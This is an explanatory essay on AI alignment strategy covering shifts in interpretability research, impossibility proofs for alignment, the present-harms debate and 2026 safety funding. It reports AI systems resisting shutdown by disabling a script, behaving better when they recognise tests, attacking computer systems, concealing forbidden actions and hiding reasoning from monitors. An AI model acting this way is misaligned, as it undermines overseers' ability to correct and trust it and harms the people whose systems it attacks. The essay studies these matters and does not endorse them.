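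Other obstacles had little to do with autoencoders. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts can compensate, so the experiment can mislead them about what the disabled part did. Newer models also reason at length and use tools, so explaining a single step is not enough to explain the long chain of steps they take.

Meanwhile, simple methods were doing well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, partly because it had become much better at noticing that they were tests. Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best version of the method came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and needed no autoencoder. (Subtracting the direction might itself have caused some of the bad behaviour. The DeepMind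 team doubts this but says it is important to check.)

In another investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems, even when asked to allow the shutdown. DeepMind's researchers read its written reasoning, without needing to look inside the model, and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated that shutdown came first, it always complied. Some other companies' models still occasionally resisted after this clarification, so confusion may not explain every case.

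The team now starts from a goal that matters for safety and picks a *proxy task*, something measurable on today's models that should show progress towards the goal. For example, one group trains a hidden aim into a model and another tries to discover it. The risk is that researchers get better at the task without getting closer to the goal. A lie detector that catches only models thinking "I should lie now" would do very well on a bad test but miss a careful liar. The team recommends that researchers regularly look for flaws in their own proxy tasks, but gives no firm rule for telling when a task has stopped being useful.

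The earlier programme occupied people with scarce skills who could have been explaining puzzling behaviour, building monitors that use little compute to read a model's internal activity, or checking other teams' safety methods. But some of these projects weren't possible much earlier, since models before 2025 hardly showed the behaviour that the researchers now study. The team makes a narrower criticism of its work in 2024, which is that it should have tested autoencoders on useful tasks much sooner.

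### Anthropic's shift in December 2026

A year later Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also continues to do basic science, studying models at other levels of detail.

Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both changes weaken the method that worked so well for DeepMind in the shutdown case, which relied on reading the model's written reasoning. Claude and other models have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so companies needed to find out what the models had been "thinking".

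Several of the newer tools work well enough to use:

- Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. An improved version, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as an early result, more reliably finds the intermediate ideas the model uses in its reasoning. It does this mostly by discarding noisy data.
- Another tool translates internal activity into ordinary sentences. It can reveal that a model suspects a test without saying so. In a trial on a deliberately misaligned model, AI investigators with this tool were better at finding the cause of the fault than those without it.
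- Tools that translate activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use.

The team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Before the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment that severe, and when the company investigated afterwards, it couldn't identify a single root cause. It has since added tests of the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't complete without breaking the rules. These tests may catch a repeat, but Anthropic still finds it hard to detect the most worrying behaviour before release. So in December 2026 the company looked unlikely to reach its 2027 goal on time, although the programme had produced tools that other safety teams could use.

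### A failed method or an unsolvable problem

Wu's model shows that years of failure may be due to the approach rather than the problem. A recent argument about superposition could be an example.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the field had misread its early evidence. Cammarata had helped find the original example in 2019, a circuit in an image model where a car seemed to be hidden among unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks the car wasn't hidden there, because nothing in the network reads it back out of those neurons. Cammarata attributes the neurons' messiness to ordinary, mostly fixable faults in the model's design and to weak tools for studying it.

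The evidence is substantial. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the old image model were easy to interpret. In a model of the same size, trained on the same data but with design changes that later became standard, 99 to 100% are. In an early audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of the neuron responses had one main function and only 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had interpreted only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure.

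Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the hypothesis. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. In another response, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the results but points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether they hold for models with secret designs, though some of the work probably transfers.

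If Cammarata is right, researchers spent years building tools to untangle something that was mostly not tangled, and how well those tools worked is weak evidence about how hard interpretability is. Full explanation could still be far off, because knowing what each neuron does is much less than knowing how millions of them combine to produce a decision. But the two large teams may have moved away from the problem at a bad time, just as its main obstacle was disappearing.

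### When a shorter deadline is a reason to leave

A solvable problem can still be the wrong one to work on. As an invented example, suppose two research programmes would each take 20 years on average. One needs a single insight, which is equally likely to come at any moment. The other needs four discoveries in order, each taking five years on average.

| Years until the solution is needed | Chance of success, one insight | Chance of success, four discoveries in order |
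|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63% | 57% |
| 10 | 39% | 14% |
| 5 | 22% | 2% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.1% |

Suppose the same people could do other work worth a tenth as much as a full solution. With ten years left, they should stay in either programme. With five years left, they should stay in the one that needs a single insight but leave the one that needs four discoveries, although nothing about either problem has changed. If a problem has only a 50% chance of being solvable, its chance of being solved halves, and the programme that needs four discoveries is no longer worth pursuing even with ten years left.

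The institute's mathematics was especially vulnerable to a short deadline because a programme that builds a theory before applying it is more like the four discoveries. Full reverse-engineering may be especially vulnerable too, if researchers have to understand small models before large ones. Partial progress in interpretability has some value by itself, as Anthropic's monitors show, whereas a partial theory of how an AI can trust its successor has no immediate use.

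The deadline isn't fixed, though. If a halt gave researchers ten years instead of five, the four discoveries would be about seven times as likely to arrive in time. This is the best argument for the institute's change, because a successful campaign would help every alignment programme. Amodei proposed a different way to gain time. He argued that controls on exporting advanced chips to China could give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use for interpretability. In the example, two extra years raise the chance of the four discoveries arriving in time from about 2% to 5%.

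Extra time is useful only if somebody does the research. If everyone who understands the theory leaves to campaign for a halt, no one will be ready to use the time it provides. Each of the last few researchers in a field is therefore more valuable than a hundredth would be, and a funder can keep a small group going even when the deadline is too close to justify a large one. Good records also make it easier to resume the work later.

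Commitments made in advance help here, as they do with streetlighting. The DeepMind team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops it if there are no promising signs. It recommends extending a failed exploration no more than once, for a fixed period, and talking to somebody outside the project before continuing. Two weeks is far too short for the institute's kind of mathematics, and the team accepts that some research needs longer. But a theorist could set a limit of two years. If the promised result hasn't arrived by then, the researcher should ask whether several approaches have failed because of the same obstacle, which is a much better reason to leave than one failure.

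DeepMind's researchers give substantial weight to human-level AI arriving within two to five years, but that was not their only reason. They also think research is slower without frequent tests of progress, so they would want such tests even if human-level AI were 20 years away. Rejecting their timeline therefore doesn't answer this second argument.

### The case for staying

Leo Gao, who debated streetlighting with Wentworth, works on interpretability at OpenAI and thinks the field is giving up too soon. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he answers DeepMind's complaint about measurement by arguing that researchers do have tests of full understanding. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest ones, so progress means passing slightly weaker tests and then making them stricter.

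By that standard there has been some progress. In 2022 an explanation of one simple behaviour in a language model involved more than two dozen attention heads, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trains new models that are easier to interpret instead of explaining existing ones. Gao thinks the methods could lead to a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model of 2018, and that studying it would help with interpreting GPT-2.

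He mainly argues that people who understand why a safety method works can better predict when it will fail. A monitor that happens to catch today's models may fail on a different kind of AI without anyone knowing why. One reader added that partial tools are limited because if developers train a model to avoid whatever a monitor detects, the training also rewards it for hiding those thoughts better. Deeper understanding might let developers fix the cause.

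Another reader thought full understanding was unattainable because an AI learns more detail about the world than any person can hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid this problem, because the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. The reader still liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted them to continue. Gao concedes that the goal may be impossible, but defends it as a big bet that would be very valuable if it succeeded.

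One reader of DeepMind's announcement objected more broadly that asking which work will have the most impact steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. The reader also thought that much of the safety field had stopped even trying to solve alignment, and that older researchers, including MIRI's, had often given up too but at least knew what they had given up on. Another reader replied that nearly all progress comes from less ambitious work. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expects too many to do so because they enjoy it.

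The strongest objection to the institute's decision comes from its own complaint in 2022 that hardly anyone was working on the hard part of alignment. By that account, leaving made the neglect worse. The institute has to answer that a halt is more achievable than a solution, but this is a political claim, and years of mathematics give it no special authority on politics. People closer to Leike's view object from the opposite side, because they think the ordinary methods the institute dismissed have been improving real models. They also think a halt would delay AI's benefits and deprive researchers of new models to learn from.

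DeepMind's case is easier to weigh because it was about what the next researcher should work on, not what the whole field should do. Its team wanted more people to do practical work and called reverse-engineering one bet among several. Anthropic has since moved the same way, so practical work is less neglected than it was in 2025. If Cammarata's results also hold up, the same reasoning could now favour having the next interpretability researcher return to the problem both teams left.

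## Whether controlling AI is the right target

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants AI development to stop until researchers have solved alignment. Gerrit Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (2026) that they may never solve it, and that waiting could delay measures people already need.

### A moving target, no guarantees and harmful combinations

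The first claim is that alignment has no single fixed target. People disagree about what they want from AI, and even one person's instructions, intentions and values can conflict. Values also change, partly because of AI. If people get used to letting AI agents make decisions, they may find it more acceptable, and would then judge the agents by standards the agents had helped to change.

Judging an AI's alignment by its results doesn't help. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers caused terrible harm years later, anyone judging by results would then have to call that AI misaligned, even though it had done what its users wanted.

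Other philosophers suggest aligning AI with principles that people choose through a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible, but replies that somebody still has to define "fair". *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* gives a mathematical version of the problem. It proves that when there are enough objectives, no amount of computing power avoids the work of reaching agreement on them, and it recommends prioritizing a few.

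This is a bigger problem for aligning AI with "human values" than for getting it to do what its developers or users intend. A company that forbids its agents to break into other people's computers has set a clear enough target. Hardly anyone wants an AI to commit sabotage, so researchers can work on preventing it without first settling disputes in moral philosophy.

Großmann argues that nobody can guarantee an AI will meet even a clear target in open-ended use. Training rewards an imperfect measure of what people want, and monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know about it. Useful and harmful knowledge also overlap. Suppose a model writing a secure chat program notices an unknown flaw in standard software and carefully works around it. The odd workaround could show an attacker where the flaw is.

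The last claim is that aligned systems can still produce a harmful society together. An agency that invites public comments relies on comments taking time to write. If AI assistants write thousands of polite, legal comments for their users, they could overwhelm the agency even though no assistant has done anything wrong. Predictive policing has a similar problem. Police record more crime where they patrol more, so a program that uses those records to plan patrols can keep sending them to the same area, even when the records are accurate.

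The experiments on groups of AI agents are weaker evidence because, as Großmann admits, none established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. In one, teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. The experiments do show that good behaviour in a single agent is a poor guide to how a group will behave.

### What the theorems prove

For the claim about guarantees, Großmann relies partly on mathematics. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2021, asked whether a program could always tell in advance if another program would harm people. They proved that it couldn't:

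1. Suppose a perfect harm-checker exists. It takes any program with any input, and always gives the right answer in a finite time.
2. Take any program T that can't affect the outside world. Write a new program that runs T and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program is harmful only if T finishes, so the harm-checker can tell us whether T finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer that question for every T, so a perfect harm-checker can't exist.

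The proof assumes that the AI can run any program, with no limit on time or memory, and that the checker must judge every one correctly. The paper defines containment as stopping harmful actions while allowing all others. A guard that blocks every action it can't confirm is harmless would be safe but would not meet this definition.

The proof also doesn't apply if programs have a time limit. If people stop every program after a million steps, the checker can run each one in isolation for that many steps and see whether it reaches the harmful part. Predicting which actions harm people in the real world would still be very hard, but for reasons unrelated to Turing's theorem.

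Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people already run billions of programs without proof of safety, and trust them for practical purposes. They doubt that anyone could trust a superintelligence in the same way, but say their mathematics can't settle the question.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, asks for a method of certifying AI systems that has three properties. It never passes a misaligned system (soundness), never fails an aligned one (completeness), and runs in a reasonable time (tractability, in a different sense from a funder's). Agarwal argues that no method has all three over an unlimited range of inputs, but that any two are possible:

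| Property given up | Example | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable running time | Exact solvers | Correct answers, but only for fairly small networks |
| Completeness | Checking a limited range of inputs | A guarantee within that range |
| Soundness | Ordinary safety tests | Evidence, but no guarantee |

The first part of the argument is about computation. Checking a property is NP-hard even for simple kinds of neural network, so if P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, no method is fast on every network. For systems that can carry out any computation, no method works on every system, even slowly. Agarwal notes that today's language models don't strictly belong to that class, because they have limited memory and precision.

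The other part is about evidence. Agarwal illustrates it with a toy system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values. A tester who tries only 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 can't tell them apart, so a tester who must never pass a bad system has to fail both.

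But a tester who knows where the boundary is can distinguish the two systems with a single input, such as 0.05, for which the aligned system outputs 1 and the misaligned one outputs 0. The proof avoids this by allowing the boundary to be anywhere the tester hasn't tested. For systems in general, Agarwal assumes that any finite set of tests leaves some aligned system and some misaligned system with identical answers. That is reasonable for a language model, which can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, but the argument depends mostly on this assumption.

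The proof about evidence also covers only what a checker learns by trying inputs. Someone who could read θ directly would compare it with 0.05. Interpretability researchers hope to do something like this with real networks, where the relevant facts are spread over billions of numbers. The result about computation limits them too, but only in the worst case.

### Why more work can still be worthwhile

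Both papers rule out a perfect general method, but they don't show that aligned systems can't exist or that the next million dollars of research would achieve nothing. Doubt about whether a complete solution is possible lowers the value of seeking one, as the threshold model calculation showed. However, most alignment research also aims at partial improvements, which these theorems allow.

In Agarwal's toy example, nine tests leave at least 5% of possible systems undecided if the boundary falls in the worst place, while 999 tests could reduce that to 0.05%. Agarwal also trained a small network and used a sound checker to check whether it obeyed a safety rule. The checker could certify a box covering 49% of the intended region, but not one covering 64%. Better methods might certify more of the region, although large networks have far more cases to cover.

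Whether partial improvement is enough depends on the harm. If AI agents carry out a billion tasks and one in a million goes badly wrong, there will be 1,000 failures. Research that makes the agents ten times as reliable would prevent 900 of them, which could be well worth funding.

If any one of those failures would be an irreversible catastrophe, cutting the expected number from 1,000 to 100 is almost useless, because at least one is still practically certain. Getting the chance of catastrophe down to about 10% would take a 10,000-fold reduction in expected failures. This is Großmann's best argument against settling for nearly perfect alignment. But the reduction needn't all come from alignment. If researchers make the agents 100 times as reliable, and a separate safeguard stops 99% of the remaining failures, together they achieve the 10,000-fold reduction, as long as the safeguard doesn't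 miss the same cases.

A stronger impossibility proof could still change priorities. *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* proposes a prize, perhaps $10 million, for proving that alignment is impossible. The prize would cost little if nobody won it. A clear proof would greatly strengthen the case for regulation, but only if it showed that the systems companies want to build will be dangerous, not just that nobody can certify them as safe.

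### Individual systems or institutions

Großmann calls alignment "an important form of risk control" but objects to treating it as a complete solution. Großmann wants money to go now into making institutions and societies more resilient, which includes watching for harm after AI systems are in use, responding quickly, and holding the people who deploy AI responsible for what it does.

The paper doesn't estimate how much good either kind of work would do per dollar. Its standard of proof gives no reason to prefer one over the other, because institutions offer no guarantees either. If the effects of AI on a complex society are hard to predict, the effects of a new law are too.

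The best split depends on how the two kinds of protection fit together. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI systems have an 80% chance of behaving well and institutions have a 40% chance of coping with AI, independently of each other:

| | Chance of a bad outcome if both are needed | Chance of a bad outcome if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 68% | 12% |
| Systems improve to 90% | 64% | 6% |
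| Institutions improve to 50% | 60% | 10% |

Institutions are weaker than the systems, so a ten-point improvement in institutions does more good than the same improvement in the systems if both are needed, and less good if either one is enough.

An agency flooded with public comments needs both well-behaved AI and strong institutions, since well-behaved assistants don't protect it if it can't cope with the volume. Either is enough when an agent might delete a company's files, because a company with good backups can recover them. Most of Großmann's examples require both, so they support spending more on institutions. A takeover by a misaligned superintelligence might fit neither category, because institutions may be no defence once it has happened. They would have to act beforehand, for example by keeping the system from being built.

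### Present harms or loss of control

People argued about priorities in AI long before Großmann's paper. Those who put present harms first object to spending on disasters that may never happen while AI is already hurting people. In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender list wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They also describe software that helps employers underpay workers, and badly paid contractors whose work labelling toxic material is often traumatic.

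Hanna and Bender argue that these people go without protection because companies use talk of extinction to direct regulators towards imaginary dangers and away from what their products do now. Bender was still making this argument in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes the fear of "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until researchers have dealt with speculative risks.

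People who put loss of control first, by contrast, worry most about running out of time. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes that companies are racing to build systems smarter than people although nobody knows how to make such systems behave as intended. Laws and treaties can take years or decades to put in place, so he argues that governments can't wait until the danger is obvious, when it would be too late to prepare. Bengio also thinks that threats to democracy and human rights deserve much more attention than they get.

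*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) suggests that much of the divide is between people who prefer to work on harms that are certain and those who prefer to work on harms that would be extreme. Many researchers worry about both. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. More than half thought that false information, worsening inequality and several other scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern. Depending on how the question was worded, 38 to 51% also gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

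Tractability is also part of the dispute. *Mind the Gap!* reports a common complaint that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for engineers to act on. But many remedies for present harms don't need an engineer. A court can order an employer to repay stolen wages, and a city can stop its police from using a faulty system. People who think alignment has no clear plan could make the same complaint about it.

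### Money, researchers and attention

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. It is reasonable to care about both, but a given dollar or working day can only go to one project. Whether the two causes compete depends on the resource.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports the complaint that existential risk draws funds away from present harms, and notes that people in alignment dispute the imbalance. Funding one cause takes money from the other only if the funder would consider both. A civil-rights foundation probably wouldn't have given more to fairness research if it had never heard of superintelligence. But a government research agency with one budget for AI does have to choose between the two causes.

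*Views on AI aren't binary* also reports a belief that the alignment side is better at recruiting students. Competition for researchers is probably strongest among students, because they haven't specialised yet. Established researchers mostly collaborate within their own field, but in the data behind *Mind the Gap!*, 51% of authors with at least two papers had published work that matched keywords from both fields. A single keyword was enough to count, so this doesn't show that half of them could easily switch. The links between the fields also depend on few people. 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections, so losing one researcher who works in both fields could do more damage than losing one who works in only one.

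*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction argument into its premises: talk of extinction creates hype, gives technology executives more influence, and turns companies and politicians towards the future, all at the expense of work on present harms. The paper finds little support for the argument. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the hype, and executives were already influential. Politicians still act on present harms; California's governor, for example, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

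They also cite a 2023 review that found that ethics organisations kept getting funds and that public interest in present harms held steady or grew. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the talk of extinction. ChatGPT could have raised interest in every AI issue while some still lost out to others. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI.

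### Experiments on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide the best direct test of the effect on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

They assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. The fourth group read no headlines. The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings:

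| What people rated | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happens (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

\* Statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

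The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but didn't reliably make them less worried about immediate harms. People in all the groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

The fall of 0.42 in May is the only result that looks like distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it didn't recur in the larger experiment in June. However, half the participants in May were British and all of those in June were American, so the June experiment can't rule out an effect in Britain.

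Hoes and Gilardi didn't measure effects on funding. Someone can rate every risk highly, but a foundation that gives more to one cause has less for another. The experiments also tested only one short exposure, so they couldn't show how years of coverage affect editors, legislators or students choosing a career. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says the finding doesn't settle questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

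A more direct test would show grant-makers the same headlines and then ask them to divide a fixed sum between alignment, discrimination, surveillance and causes unrelated to AI. If the money for alignment came from the unrelated causes, campaigners against present harms would have less reason to worry about losing funding.

### Work that serves both aims

People who helped organise the 2023 statement on extinction risk argue in TIME that present and future harms share root causes. If so, some work should help with both, probably including independent auditing.

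An auditor of a facial-recognition system measures how often it matches a photograph to the wrong person and compares error rates across groups. An auditor of an AI agent gives it tasks and checks whether it stays within its authorised limits. Both auditors need a legal right of access, independence from the developer, and a regulator who will act on what they find.

Suppose those shared arrangements cost $6 million and each set of tests costs $2 million. If each side values its own audits at $7 million, neither would pay $8 million to set up a system alone. Together they would pay $10 million for audits worth $14 million to them. When the two sides don't talk to each other, projects like this can go unfunded even though both would gain.

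Audits won't serve both aims equally well. If an auditor runs 3,000 realistic tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. That is useful to know for a system that matches faces, but it helps very little in assessing the risk of a catastrophe that might happen once in a billion tasks, or in detecting a model that behaves well because it recognises the test. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that methods which work only on present systems could create a false sense of security about later ones.

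Reducing present harms might also make catastrophe less likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now could worsen other existential risks. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* points out that a flawed, not very intelligent system could cause mass deaths if a government connected it to nuclear weapons. These links are plausible, but the 2022 paper leaves estimating their likelihood to later research. Without such estimates, a funder who cares mainly about extinction can't tell whether reducing present harms such as discrimination is a good way to prevent it.

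### Where the aims conflict

In other cases, a funder does have to choose. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data. Doing so could be a priority for someone worried about discrimination, but it may do nothing to stop a capable system from pursuing the wrong goals.

Some safety tools could make present harms worse. Großmann cites a 2026 paper arguing that the methods researchers use to align models can also help governments censor and manipulate people. Monitoring has a similar drawback, since a company that records everything its users ask can catch more misuse but also learns more about their private lives.

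The conflict over secrecy may be the hardest to resolve. Hanna and Bender complain that nobody can check OpenAI's claims about GPT-4 because the company won't describe its training data. People who fear loss of control often want companies to guard their most capable models closely, since nobody can recall a model once it has been copied. Giving vetted auditors access on the company's own computers would partly meet both demands, but it would leave out researchers and activists whom the company or the government doesn't trust. They may be the most likely to notice harms that everyone else has missed.

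## The funding decisions of 2026

Auditors, alignment theorists and campaigners against present harms compete for donors' money. In 2026 the donors who care most about advanced AI had far more to give than before, and some made very large funding decisions within weeks.

### Who pays for safety research

Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2026, including $352 million in August, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). That was nearly three times the $351 million it committed in 2025, which was itself up from $168 million in 2024. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* article that calls Moskovitz the biggest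 funder of AI safety non-profits.

A commitment is a promise of money, often for several years. Redwood Research's latest grant is more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, got $68 million over three. If grantees spent every grant evenly over two years, starting in the year of the commitment, they would spend about $675 million of Coefficient Giving's money in 2026.

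Outside estimates can be much lower. Impatient_Longtermist's estimate of global safety spending in 2024 works out at roughly $100 million, well below what Coefficient Giving alone committed that year. Part of the gap may come from counting commitments instead of spending, and part from security work and training programmes, which only some people count as safety. The gap matters to anyone using neglectedness to choose a cause because, with logarithmic returns, a donor who believes the total is $100 million when it is $168 million will overestimate the value of the next dollar by about two-thirds.

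Other funders are much smaller. FAR.AI, a research group, raised over $30 million in 2025 from several funders, including Coefficient Giving (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, the Astralis Foundation invited proposals in autumn 2026 for about $10 million in grants on what countries other than the United States and China can do. These figures exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

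Jones thought most scenarios could justify spending 1% of American GDP, or about $300 billion. Even $1 billion is a small fraction of that. Anthropic raised more than $80 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026.

### What the $40 billion a year covers

Much more money may be coming. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports an expected $40 billion a year. Not all of that is for AI safety, although the title could easily suggest it is.

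The $40 billion figure covers all charitable giving from AI wealth, including health, animal welfare and any other cause the new donors choose. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, gave it in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Berger started from an estimate of $370 billion in new charitable assets if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public, and supposed that donors would spend 10% of it a year. That gives $37 billion a year, or "$40-ish billion" in Berger's words. In a July discussion recorded in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger called the figure highly uncertain.

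The asset estimate comes from Ransohoff's *The third wave of American philanthropy* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $220 billion in May 2026, so it holds well over half of the expected money. Most of the rest depends on Anthropic's seven founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and on its employees, whose donations the company matches.

Anthropic's listing made part of this more certain. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company was valued at $1.5 trillion and has pledged 5% of its shares, which would be worth $75 billion at that price. But nobody has promised a specific share of the $37 billion to safety. If safety gets 5% of that money, it will receive about $1.9 billion a year, nearly twice what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. If it gets 1%, it will receive about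 as much as Coefficient Giving committed in 2025.

The money may also arrive late. Allardice and Goldberg (2026), who run the charity GiveDirectly and the donor network Founders Pledge, write that donor-advised funds hold more than $300 billion. Donors get their tax deduction when they pay into a fund and can choose a charity years later. The funds pay out about a quarter of their money a year, and at that rate 42% of a gift remains after three years. At the 10% rate in Berger's calculation, 73% remains, so a donor who thinks superintelligence could arrive in three years would leave most of the money unspent.

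Stan worries instead that outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' share prices. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two groups to investigate, including Redwood Research, which relies largely on grants from Coefficient Giving. The link to share prices is indirect, and Moskovitz has said publicly that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. He and Tuna also moved their Anthropic shares to a non-profit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. Still, the non-profit will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

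### A $160 million bet on theory

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, a new non-profit originally called Sequent. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and earlier helped establish RLHF at OpenAI. Other founders come from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment.

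In its launch statement, Resolution argues that AI companies mostly react to faults as they find them. It says the companies' methods work, but nobody can explain when they will stop working. Before anyone trains a superintelligence, Resolution wants reasons to expect that good behaviour in tests will carry over to long tasks in the real world.

Some of those reasons might come from a better theory of how neural networks learn. Others might come from *asymptotic guarantees*, such as a proof that training an AI through debate makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare given enough training time and data. Nobody has proved this for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to. It plans to prove such results under simplifying assumptions, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can. Even a perfect theorem of this kind might not specify how much data is enough, and the amount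 required could be more than anyone has.

Resolution doesn't consider any one of its approaches highly likely to succeed, so it is pursuing several and hopes that each will fill gaps in the others. Debate, for instance, is useless if a safe strategy for the debaters exists in theory but training never reaches it. Learning theory might show which strategies training does reach. Irving's group thinks researchers find these connections by talking every day. If superintelligence is three years away, separate organisations that swap ideas every six months would have six chances to find them.

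Theory is usually slow, which makes it an odd choice for people who expect superintelligence within a few years. The Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, an older article based on an interview with Cotton-Barratt, gives the more usual advice that with five years left, researchers should perhaps do only the most essential work, such as making AI systems more transparent, while with thirty they have time for more theory. Resolution answers that AI can now do much of the research. Coding agents, which improved rapidly from late 2025, can run experiments, and in 2026 AI models began to settle open problems in mathematics.

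Resolution also thinks theory makes automation safer, because it gives people a second way to catch mistakes. Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 research ideas, of which ten are good. An experimental test that passes 90% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones leaves nine good ideas and 99 bad ones. If researchers then apply a theoretical check that is just as accurate but makes different mistakes, about eight good ideas and ten bad ones remain, few enough to read carefully. But if the same bad ideas pass both checks, the second check is almost no help.

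### The conditions

In its announcement of the grant, Resolution says that $108 million is the base and $52 million depends on successful hiring and the need for computing power. It aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

Holding money back makes sense when nobody knows how fast a new organisation can grow. If there were a 30% chance that Resolution couldn't use the extra $52 million well, the condition would save an expected $15.6 million for other grants. But the conditions concern the research's inputs rather than its results, so Resolution could hire 80 excellent people, use a huge amount of computing power and collect the full $160 million without discovering anything.

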